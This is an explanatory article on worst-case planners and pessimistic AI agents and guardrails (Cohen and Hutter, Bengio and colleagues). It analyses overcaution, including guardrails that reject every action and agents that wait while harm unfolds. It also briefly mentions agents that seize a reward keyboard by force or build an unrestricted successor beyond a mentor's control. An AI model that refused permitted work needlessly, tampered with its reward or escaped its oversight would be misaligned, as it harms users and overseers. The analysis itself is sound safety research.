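# Overconservatism, paralysis and unsafe inaction in worst-case planners

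## What a worst-case planner is and how it comes to choose inaction

A worst-case planner is a decision-making system that judges each course of action by its worst possible outcome and picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald set out this rule in 1950. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi recalled that some version of it was the prevailing view of rational choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until too many of its recommendations came to look absurd. Engineers kept using it, and control theory, robotics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) all have their own forms. AI safety researchers have also taken it up, because it might keep a capable system from causing disasters that nobody thought to list in advance.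 But such a planner can lose most of its usefulness, find no action acceptable, or do nothing when inaction causes harm.

A few terms are needed throughout. A world model is a description, written by an engineer or learned from data, that predicts what follows from each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in whatever situation comes up; a single action is the simplest kind. The value of a policy under a given model is the reward it would collect on average if that model were true. The planner does not commit to one model. It holds an uncertainty set, the collection of models it treats as possible (some papers write "ambiguity set"), and gives each policy a worst-case value, which is the lowest value the policy has under any model in the set. Then it takes the policy with the highest worst-case value. Write M for the uncertainty set and V(π, ν) for the value of policy π under model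 ν, and the planner solves

max over π of [ min over ν in M of V(π, ν) ].

The rule is called maximin because it maximizes the minimum expected return across the models. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for the setting that most of the mathematics covers, where the models differ in the probability of moving from one state to another. The planner judges each policy by its worst model, but within any one model it averages over chance, as other planners do.

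### Why anyone plans this way

Doing whatever the best available model recommends, the obvious alternative to worst-case planning, works badly even if the model was built carefully. Every model has errors, which make some actions look better than they are and others worse. A planner that picks the highest-scoring action therefore tends to pick one whose score is too high.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, ran into this with a scenario from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, trained a neural network to simulate the game, and then trained a small controller entirely inside that simulation. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and it could make a fireball vanish as it started to form.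 Neither trick works in the real game. With the network's randomness set low, the controller averaged 2,060 steps in the simulated game and 196 in the real one, where random play averages 210. Turning the randomness up made the simulation harder to exploit, and a controller trained that way scored 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game. When the randomness was turned up again, the real score fell to 753. Adding noise is not worst-case planning, but it involves the same trade-off, in which a harsher model protects the planner up to a point and then lowers its performance.

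The problem also arises outside games. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, with the simulation set up so that no assignment could beat a random one. A published method that optimises against a fitted model and then scores the result with a model still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Splitting the data so that one model chooses and a different one scores does not reliably fix this. Of 55 recent papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

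A more accurate model helps somewhat. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers a rich enough range of policies and sets aside cases where every policy scores the same. It proves that if a model and reality then disagree at all about the ranking of policies, there is a reversal somewhere, meaning a pair of policies where one scores strictly higher in the model and the other scores strictly higher in reality. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The theorem doesn't give the size of the reversal, and a small one may not matter, but the paper also proves an upper bound on the size, which grows with the square of the planning horizon. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.001 at each step. A planner with an effective horizon of 10 steps then risks a reversal of up to about 0.1, out of a possible total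 of 10. At 100 steps, the reversal could be as large as about 10 out of 100. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and attributed this to a short horizon and to replanning at every step.

So planning with a single model often works, but it puts no lower bound on performance. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) shows by construction that a policy optimal for one model can do about as badly as an arbitrary policy if a different model is true. The maximin rule supplies a lower bound because an action scores well only if it does well under every model in the set. An action that exploits an error in one model therefore gains nothing from it if another model lacks that error.

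Another argument for maximin is that the real environment may not be among the planner's models. A planner that weights its models by probability has its strongest guarantees only if the real environment, or something very close to it, is among them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is implausible when the world contains the planner itself and other systems as complex as it is. The planner can then become very confident in something false. The paper proposes leaving some uncertainty unweighted where there is no basis for assigning probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and judging policies by the worst admissible case. The objection to averaging seems fair, but it does not make maximin safe by default, because the worst-case guarantee holds only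 if reality is no worse than the worst model in the set.

### Repair or wait

In an invented example of how the rule works, a maintenance system has detected a vibration in a pump and can either repair the pump now or wait. It has four models of the cause, each weighted by how probable it is given the evidence. In model A, a bearing is worn but stable. In B, the bearing is getting worse. In C, the casing is cracked, and opening it will wreck the pump. In D, a blockage will burst the pump unless somebody clears it.

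| Model | Weight | Value of repairing | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0.08 | 6 | −5 |
| C | 0.015 | −100 | 0 |
| D | 0.005 | 10 | −120 |

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes one way to choose which models go into the uncertainty set. Its idealised learning agent ranks its models by weight and adds them, starting with the most likely, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means a larger set and, on the natural reading, a more cautious agent. Here is what the pump system does as the threshold rises, assuming that it must commit to one action and cannot choose at random.

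| Threshold | Models in the set | Worst case if it repairs | Worst case if it waits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | A | 10 | 0 | Repair |
| 95% | A, B | 6 | −5 | Repair |
| 99% | A, B, C | −100 | −5 | Wait |
| 99.9% | A, B, C, D | −100 | −120 | Repair |

Averaged over all four models by weight, repairing is worth about 8.0 and waiting about −1.0. Planners at three of the four thresholds choose to repair. The 99% planner waits, giving up about nine units of expected value to avoid a disaster with a probability of 1.5%. Waiting would have the higher expected value only if the probability of the cracked casing rose to nearly 10%, with the increase taken from model A.

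Waiting wins at 99% because the set contains one model in which repairing is a catastrophe and none in which waiting is worse than a nuisance. The rule favours whichever option has the fewest and mildest bad models against it, not inaction as such. For many systems that option is to do nothing, because designers and data both tend to supply more ways for acting to go wrong than for doing nothing to go wrong.

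The last row shows that a larger set does not always mean more inaction. Adding one model, with a third of the weight of the model that caused the waiting, makes the planner go back to repairing. The guarantee, which is the worst-case value of the chosen action, can never rise as models are added. Here it falls from 10 to 6 to −5 to −100. In this example the planner waits only at thresholds from 98% to just under 99.5%, so raising the threshold does not always make it more timid.

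Harsanyi argued that it is irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on a very unlikely contingency, however small its probability. Model C is an example, because once it is in the set, it counts for as much at 1.5% as it would at 60%. He granted that maximin often gives reasonable answers, but thought it did so only where it roughly agrees with expected value. In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. With that condition, Sunstein concedes a good deal to Harsanyi, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis might well recommend the same precautions.

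The comparison of 8.0 with −1.0 is decisive if the weight of 0.015 is a real estimate, and nearly worthless if somebody made it up. But the recipe above also uses the weights to decide which models to include. Anyone who considers the weights too unreliable for averaging therefore needs to explain why they are reliable enough for this selection.

An operator who is tired of watching the 99% planner wait can also easily get it to act by lowering the threshold to 95%. Repairs then resume because the planner no longer accounts for the possibility of a cracked casing, even though nobody has inspected the casing.

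### Why familiar actions win

The numbers in the pump example were given as part of the problem, but a system that learns has to get them from lopsided experience.

Suppose a planner can do a job in two ways. The usual method has succeeded 700 times in 1,000 attempts, and a new one has succeeded 9 times in 10. The best estimates of their success rates are 70% and 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval puts the usual method's rate no lower than about 67%, while the new method's could be as low as 60%. If the uncertainty set contains every rate inside those intervals, the maximin rule picks the usual method. The planner then collects its next thousand observations on the usual method, so the interval for the new one never narrows.

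*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of this. In its setting, the local uncertainty about an action in a given state is at most a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried that action there. Data remove bad models from the set for frequently tried actions but not for untried ones. Derman and colleagues use the same uncertainty to encourage exploration instead. They add a randomly scaled term to each action's score that is larger where uncertainty is larger, so the agent sometimes tries actions it knows little about.

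A completely new action poses a worse problem than a wide interval. One possible model matches the truth until the agent first takes that action, then predicts zero reward forever. It fits all the data so far exactly as well as the truth does, so the data provide no evidence against it. If the uncertainty set is large enough to include this model, the model stays in the set until somebody takes the action. Cohen and Hutter deliberately use models of this kind, writing that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty." Their agent avoids getting stuck by handing some decisions to a human or another trusted policy.

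This is most of the reason why worst-case planners favour the status quo, since carrying on as before is usually the option with the longest record. But that record is useful only to the extent that past conditions match current ones. If the pump has been left alone for ten thousand hours without vibrating, that shows that waiting is safe when there is no vibration, but there is a vibration now. A planner that counts all of those hours as evidence about waiting in general will rule out model D using observations that never tested it.

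### Overconservatism, paralysis and unsafe inaction

People complain that cautious systems "freeze" or "do nothing", and the complaint covers three different failures with different remedies.

Overconservatism means giving up value to guard against possibilities that don't exist or are too unlikely to justify the loss. In Harsanyi's example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that can be reached in time only by plane. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires taking the bad job, however small the risk and however good the alternative. Harsanyi added that, by the same reasoning, one could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

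Harsanyi objected to judging each option by its worst possible outcome, which is harsher than the rule defined above. A planner that takes the worst case over models would fly to Chicago, provided that every model in its set puts the chance of a crash at one in several million. It would refuse only if the set also included a model on which this flight was likely to crash. His objection therefore applies more strongly to this planner when its set includes more extreme models. Derman and colleagues attribute overly conservative plans to oversized sets and to standard methods that pick a separate worst case for every state, even where those cases could not all be true together. Abate and colleagues add that the rule treats nature as an opponent when it usually is not one. The wind, for example, does not change in response to a drone's flight plan.

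Overconservatism need not look like inaction, either. Evacuating a city on a faint rumour of a flood would qualify.

A planner is paralysed when its rule no longer selects any action, either because no action passes its test or because every action has the same minimal worst-case value. Suppose a patient learns that an operation could kill him and that the untreated illness could kill him too. If he compares only the worst that can happen, the options are equal and he has no reason to choose one over the other. Abate and colleagues give a formal version. An agent is in a state that gives no reward and wants to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action gets it there with an unknown probability, which might be zero, and the other with twice that probability. If the probability is zero, neither action can reach the rewarding state, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero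 and maximin ranks them equally. Yet the second action is better in every model where the probability is above zero.

Their repair is a tie-breaker among the policies with the best worst-case value. It discards a policy if another does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. This keeps the worst-case guarantee and adds little computation, and it is hard to see an argument against it. It would not help the patient, because each of the two options is better than the other under some model, so the tie-breaker would discard neither.

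Unsafe inaction is harm that results from stopping, waiting or keeping to the status quo. A bystander who withholds chest compressions from someone in cardiac arrest, for fear of breaking a rib, avoids an injury but allows a death. In such cases the decision rule may have worked as intended and returned a definite answer that was harmful. Paralysis often leads to unsafe inaction because a system that finds no acceptable action still has to do something as time passes. Engineers commonly give it a fallback action such as stopping, which can be safe or unsafe depending on where the system stops.

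Doing nothing is an action, and its consequences vary from model to model like those of any other. This is easy to overlook when setting up the problem. Harsanyi's New Yorker stays at home because Harsanyi assumed, in a parenthesis, that the chance of dying in New York for other reasons is zero. Without that assumption, the worst outcome is death in both cities, so a rule that compares only worst outcomes gives no reason to prefer either, and the result is paralysis instead of overconservatism.

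The pump example shows the same result in numbers. Suppose the designer treats waiting as the neutral baseline and enters 0 for it under every model. The planner now waits at both 99% and 99.9%, although it previously repaired at 99.9%. Adding models cannot change this choice, because the worst case for repairing can only get worse while the worst case for waiting stays at 0. Under model D, the pump is still blocked and still bursts.

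Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, made this argument against strong forms of the precautionary principle, the legal doctrine that puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk. He called the doctrine "literally paralyzing" because inaction also creates risks, so the principle, applied evenly, forbids inaction along with everything else. The law professor Noah Sachs replies, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, that the principle makes firms research the dangers of their products before harm occurs, and that it neither requires the elimination of all risk nor ignores trade-offs. This answers the charge of paralysis, but it does so by requiring evidence about the new product in particular, and someone still has to quantify the harm of going without it.

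## Pessimistic Bayesian agents that ask a mentor or reject risky actions

The planner in the pump example had nobody to ask, so it had to choose an action even when every option had a terrible worst case. Cohen and Hutter's agent can instead defer to a mentor, which is a human or another trusted policy. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with a mentor will probably never be the first to cause any given disaster, even one its designers could not have described in advance. The proof also shows how much pessimism the agent needs, and the required level is high.

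### How the agent decides

The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and repeats this forever without resets. It starts with a countable list of models, which must include the real environment, gives each a prior probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. The models may let the next observation depend on the entire history, so the agent can account for the possibility that an action that worked before will fail later. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and values also lie between 0 and 1.

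At each step, the agent builds its uncertainty set as in the pump example, with enough models that their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds the maximin policy, whose worst-case value is Y. The agent also keeps a list of models of the mentor. To decide whether to follow the policy or defer to the mentor, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random, each with its current probability, and computes X, the value that this mentor would achieve in this world. It then draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, the mentor chooses the action; otherwise, the agent follows the policy.

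For example, Z could be uniform between 0 and 2. If the agent's best plan has a worst-case value Y of 0.5 and the sampled mentor would earn X = 0.7, the agent defers when Z is below 0.2, which happens 10% of the time. A higher β can lower Y but doesn't affect X, so a more pessimistic agent defers more often.

If Y is exactly 0, the agent always defers to the mentor, regardless of the random test. Cohen and Hutter call this the "zero condition." Every policy is then tied at the minimum value, which is paralysis, and the agent responds by asking the mentor. To keep such ties from recurring forever, the rewards the agent actually receives must always exceed some small positive bound.

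### Why it leaves new things alone

The main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns any event E that a computer could recognise from the history within some limit on time and memory, such as the first press of a big red button. Here μ is the real environment, and μ_E is the model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's list contains every model up to a certain complexity, and checking for E adds little complexity, so μ_E is on the list. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, c_E, however much the agent learns before then.

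Suppose β is high enough to bring μ_E into the set. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of 0. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value if one exists. Otherwise, the zero condition makes it defer to the mentor. Without that condition the proof would fail, because the agent breaks ties arbitrarily and might pick the action that causes E.

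It remains to show that μ_E stays in the set for the agent's whole life. Its probability is always c_E times that of the true model, which could fall if early evidence happened to be misleading. It rarely falls far. The reciprocal of the true model's probability never rises on average, and Cohen and Hutter compare it to a share price. If the price had a better than one in ten chance of ever rising tenfold, an investor could buy, wait for the rise and make money on average, which is impossible with a price that isn't expected to grow. So the true model's probability has at most a one in ten chance of ever dropping to a tenth of its starting value, w(μ). The same reasoning for other multiples gives the bound. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

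1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

To see what this demands, take c_E = 0.001 and w(μ) = 0.01.

| β | Share of belief left out (1 − β) | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | None |
| 0.99999 | 1 in 100,000 | None |
| 0.999999 | 1 in 1 million | 90% |
| 0.9999999 | 1 in 10 million | 99% |

With these numbers, the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that ignores 1% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter reply that w(μ) matters less than it seems, because the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time and start from what it had learned. This does help, but even if the true model ended up with nearly all the probability, 99% assurance would require the agent to ignore no more than about 1 part in 100,000 of its belief. More watching would not relax that limit, because experience without E does not change c_E. The value of c_E also falls quickly as E becomes harder to describe.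 Under a common kind of prior, which halves a model's probability for every extra bit of program, an event that takes 30 extra bits to specify has a c_E of about one in a billion.

A set this large also contains the corresponding zero-reward model for every other new event that is at least as simple as E, whether the event is a catastrophe or a cure. The agent cannot tell these events apart, so it avoids them all.

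### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The models that keep a non-negligible probability eventually predict the consequences of the agent's actual actions correctly, so the agent's worst-case estimate of its own policy's value becomes accurate. If the mentor could still do clearly better, X would keep exceeding Y by a clear margin, and the agent would keep asking until it had learned what the mentor does.

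Both results are about the limit of infinite time, and neither bounds how long the agent takes to get close. An agent could defer at every step for its first thousand years without contradicting either one. At the time, the agent's designers knew of no finite performance bound for environments this general, except on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. In these environments one wrong move can ruin everything that follows, which rules out the usual bounds on cumulative loss.

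Matching the mentor is also not much use if the agent was supposed to improve on that person. In a toy case, the agent does improve on a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. For realistic environments, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with almost no pessimism would be close to optimal, and people are not, so a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than people unless performance drops sharply at some point as β rises. For an agent with β = 0.99, they ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, and hesitantly answer "very often."

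That seems right for β = 0.99. But with the numbers in the table, safety requires β = 0.9999999, and people presumably overlook a pattern much less often when it is 99.99999% likely to be real. The argument for usefulness and the guarantee of safety therefore apply to agents with very different levels of pessimism.

When Cohen announced his and Hutter's design in February 2020, he wrote that it was not clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where one could be confident of its safety. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for the Alignment Newsletter, took this to mean that a safe agent might always defer and so be useless. Shah still thought the idea valuable, but doubted that any method without any knowledge of human values could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques.

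Cohen's best reply is that avoiding some dangers may take far less pessimism than the theorem requires. Suppose the agent has two theories, one that its rewards depend on how satisfied its operators are, and another that they depend on which keys somebody presses on a particular keyboard. An agent that believed only the keyboard theory would have reason to seize the keyboard, by force if necessary. If the agent also considers the satisfaction theory, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value, because the operators would hate it. Both theories are simple and fit the data, so even a moderately pessimistic agent should consider both. This argument is plausible, but unlike the theorem, it relies on a guess about which theories the agent will rank near the top.

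### When waiting is the dangerous choice

The theorem applies to waiting as it does to any other action, so waiting for the first time in a new kind of emergency counts as an unprecedented event. If the set contains a model in which that wait ends all reward, and every alternative is just as new, the zero condition makes the agent ask the mentor. This is better than entering 0 for waiting under every model, which caused the pump to burst, but waiting is rarely as new as the alternatives.

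If the agent runs a reservoir that is filling with rain, the only way to prevent a flood may be to open a spillway gate that nobody has ever opened. Because opening the gate is new, some model in the set predicts zero reward from that moment on. Waiting is familiar and brings the usual rewards until the flood comes. Waiting therefore has a positive worst-case value, while opening the gate has a worst-case value of zero. The agent's own plan is to wait, and the zero condition does not apply. One of the first readers of Cohen and Hutter's announcement complained of a conservative that "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance."

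The random test might still save the town by making the agent defer to the mentor. Suppose waiting has a worst-case value of 0.3 and a mentor who opened the gate would achieve 0.8. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 25% chance of deferring at each step, and about a 76% chance of deferring at least once in five steps. This works only if the agent already expects the mentor to open the gate, even though it has never seen the mentor act in this situation.

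Defining E as the flood itself doesn't help either. Once the flood appears in the agent's observations, any next action completes the event, so every policy scores zero under μ_E and the agent defers. Formally, the mentor then takes the action at which E happens, so the theorem holds even though the town has already flooded.

A better choice of E would be "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause a flood with probability at least p," which covers waiting as well as acting. Cohen noted when announcing his and Hutter's design that this is also a legitimate event, but may be too complex for the class of events the theorem covers. A program that recognises it has to forecast floods, which is harder than detecting them.

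A corollary of the theorem comes closer to what the town needs. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided again that a program can recognise such actions within the limits on time and memory. If the mentor would never leave the gate shut in such rain, an agent with β close enough to 1 almost certainly won't either. But "never" means with a probability of exactly zero, so the corollary offers no protection if a human operator would miss the warning and leave the gate shut on even one night in ten thousand. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) relaxes this requirement for a different agent, one that imitates a demonstrator and does not seek reward. If the probability that the demonstrator causes some event has an upper bound, so does the probability that the imitator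 causes it, and such a bound can cover an operator who rarely makes mistakes.

### How much mentoring it takes

All of these results assume that a mentor is available at every step, answers before the next step and does nothing terrible. The theorem limits only what the agent does on its own, so it doesn't rule out a mentor causing E. Human mentors can also receive more requests than they can handle.

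Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, quantify how much of the work the mentor does, using a simpler agent. They criticise the 2020 design as more complicated than necessary, with a looser safety bound and no rate of improvement. The new agent maximises expected reward instead of taking a minimum over models, but its models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large, while real rewards stay between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for that step. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this.

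The agent also hands control to its mentors for stretches at random times, so that it can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it then keeps pace with its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, which improves on a guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinite time. They also prove that the average number of steps on which it defers for safety is at most L · ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the number that a reward's weight is multiplied by for each step of delay. If L = 1,000, w(μ) = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 460,000 steps.

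But L cannot stay at 1,000, because it must double with every bit needed to describe an event if the agent is never to trigger that event before a mentor does. At 30 bits, the bound is about 490 billion steps, or nearly 16,000 years at one step per second, even without a further constant in the theorem that raises the figure. This is only an upper bound, so the real number could be far lower. The share of steps randomly handed to mentors is more certain. With the schedule in the theorem and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would be in control for about 70% of the steps around the millionth and about a quarter around the billionth. The share goes to zero, as the theorem states, but very slowly.

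The definition of novelty also has some odd consequences. A moment counts as new if a short program can pick it out from everything before it. "Stop at step one million" is a short program, so if L is large enough, the agent will hand control to a mentor at that step even when nothing is happening. If L is a thousand times the minimum needed for some event, the agent will not cause the event on its own until it has happened at least 36 times under a mentor's control. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, and that it may never reach a result that requires performance beyond any mentor's. They suggest using more adventurous mentors, with formal proofs of safety where possible. They also mention that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

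### Is too much pessimism a graceful failure?

In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes a version of the pessimistic agent that existing machine learning methods might approximate. An adversary is trained to build a world model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting the data nearly as well as the best model does. The agent then trains inside that model. Cohen concedes that if the adversary can find a plausible bad outcome for every action, the agent cannot act. He regards this as a graceful failure rather than a catastrophic one.

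Cohen's claim is sound for systems whose inaction leaves the world roughly as it was, which is true of many research assistants but few controllers. If a pessimistic chatbot won't answer a question about tax, the user can ask someone else, but when the reservoir agent fails to act, people drown.

Cohen also proposes making the agent pessimistic about some questions and neutral about the rest. It could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, since a designer can supply examples of truths and lies, and take an ordinary average over far-fetched questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would remove much pointless caution, but it would also lose the main advantage of the 2020 theorem, that nobody had to name the danger beforehand. Designers could make the agent pessimistic about whether its waiting is harming anyone, but only if they thought to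 include that question.

He also suggests reducing the pessimism until the ferry theory is too complex for the adversary to use. But that would rule out equally complex models of real hazards too, as with the pump's cracked casing.

### Rejecting actions instead of asking

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same pessimism in a separate guardrail, a program that checks another system's proposed actions and blocks the risky ones. The paper's analogy is a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which, so a majority vote could overrule that person. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can never underestimate the danger.

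Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail uses only the most probable ones. It ranks theories by probability and includes each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With the four pump models, α = 0.05 includes the worn bearing and the worsening one. Lowering α to 0.01 adds the cracked casing, and lowering it to 0.004 adds the blockage. The guardrail rejects an action if the probability of harm is above a limit C under any included theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays included forever. In that case the guardrail never underestimates a risk.

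The experiment used an "exploding bandit", a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of those features that also appear on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, and every reward includes random noise. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards also raises the risk of an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The experiment compared four guardrails, with 10,000 episodes for various values of C.

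| Guardrail | Whose estimate of the risk it compares with C | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory | Almost no explosions at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Averaging | All theories, weighted by probability | No explosions at small C; frequent ones at larger C, generally with less reward than cheating |
| Single cautious theory | The theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm | Very conservative |
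| Worst plausible theory | The most alarming theory in the set that α defines | Depends strongly on α |

Even with perfect knowledge, an agent is not safe at C = 0.1, because small risks add up. If every action had exactly a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.

With α near 1, the worst-case guardrail rejected little and the agent often died, though up to a point the agent also earned more reward. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low even when C was permissive. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse. So at settings that let the agent do much, the worst-case guardrail had no clear advantage over the averaging one.

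The set-up explains why a small α reduces performance so much. For the theorem to give 99% assurance with 1,024 equally likely theories, α must be below about 0.00001, and the guardrail then starts by taking all of them into account. Under one of these theories, every feature adds to the reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so at C = 0.1 the guardrail rejects any arm that has more than two of the ten features. In about 57% of episodes, all ten arms have more than two features, so the guardrail rejects every arm before the agent's first move. An averaging guardrail would accept arms with up to four features and would reject every arm at the start in fewer than 1% of episodes.

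A larger α brings the opposite problem. Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the estimate was usually too low for arms with a true risk of 50%. The overestimates were mostly for safer arms, where caution does little good.

When the guardrail rejects every arm, the episode ends. The agent loses any further reward it might have earned, but nothing explodes, so a guardrail that always refuses gets a perfect safety score. The experiment therefore measures overconservatism but cannot detect unsafe inaction. It could test for both if the machine also exploded when left alone for too long.

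Bengio and colleagues put "upper-bounding overcautiousness" first on their list of open problems. They want a guarantee that the guardrail does not underestimate harm and a limit on how much it overestimates harm. More data alone may not provide this, because some simple theories could fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They tentatively suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

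For some rules, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must be overcautious. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. If no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, so a guardrail might still make very few mistakes on the requests people actually send.

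The most direct attempt to count the harm of refusing is a guardrail proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded. The guardrail is a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. It blocks an answer if giving it would make harm too much more likely than staying silent would. If a warning about a gas leak has a 2% chance of leading to harm, perhaps through panic, and silence has a 10% chance, this guardrail allows the warning, whereas one with a fixed limit of 1% would block it.

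However, it does not require anyone to send the warning. Silence is the baseline, so its excess risk is zero by definition, and the guardrail never blocks it, however dangerous silence is. When the guardrail blocks an answer, Bengio and colleagues allow the system to switch to "a safe fallback policy," but someone has to supply that policy, and silence would not be a safe choice if there is a gas leak.

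## Margins, feedback and fallback states in robust control

For decades, control engineers have supplied the kind of safe fallback policy that LawZero's guardrail needs, because a machine keeps moving while its controller looks for an acceptable command. In robust control, they design controllers that work despite modelling errors and outside disturbances such as wind, as long as both stay within stated bounds. A designer who worries about surprises therefore has a reason to set wide bounds, but these can reduce performance far more than expected.

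### The price of a wider margin

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) can normally brake at 6 m/s², but a wet road or worn brakes reduce this deceleration by an unknown amount d. Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2(6 − d)), and a worst-case planner uses the largest d its model allows.

| Largest d considered (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 50 m |
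|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 m | 24 m/s |
| 3 | 67 m | 17 m/s |
| 5 | 200 m | 10 m/s |
| 6 | Never stops | 0 |

Raising d from 0 to 3 adds 33 m to the stopping distance, and raising it from 3 to 5 adds another 133 m. At d = 6 the brakes have no effect under the worst model, so the only safe speed is zero, even on an empty road. Formulas for safe following distance use the same calculation.

If the brakes can fail completely, staying parked is the right choice. But if the engineers' evidence supports a loss of at most 5.5 and someone rounds it up to 6 for safety, the calculated stopping distance goes from 400 m to infinity.

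### Plans that ignore later corrections

A planner can also find no acceptable plan when the bound on the disturbance is modest and accurate. Consider an object on a line whose position x must stay between −3 and 3. At each step the controller adds a correction u, and a disturbance w between −1 and 1 pushes the object, so its next position is

x′ = x + u + w.

The object starts at 0, and the planner must choose all its corrections in advance. Fixed corrections can shift the range of possible positions but cannot narrow it, and each step widens it by 2 units. After three steps the range is 6 units wide and just fits within the limits. After four it is 8 units wide, so every fixed plan breaks the limits under some sequence of disturbances.

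If the controller instead measures the position at each step and applies the rule u = −x, the correction cancels the current position. The next position is then w, so the object stays within 1 of the centre forever. The uncertainty set in the maximin formula is the same in both cases. Assuming that only a few steps go badly would also help the fixed plan, but feedback doesn't need that assumption. The fixed planner did worse because it chose only among lists of actions, which left out policies that respond to what happens.

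Early worst-case versions of model predictive control had this flaw. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the new state and plans again, so it uses feedback in practice. But the early versions chose each plan as though no further measurement would come. With a four-step horizon, these versions find no plan for the object on the line from any starting position. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*, call this open-loop approach "too conservative" in general.

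An engineer could get the controller working again by cutting the horizon to three steps, because its plans would no longer have to cover the fourth. This is harmless here, since the controller can always correct later, but a vehicle that plans only 30 m ahead will not account for an obstacle at 50 m until it is too late to stop.

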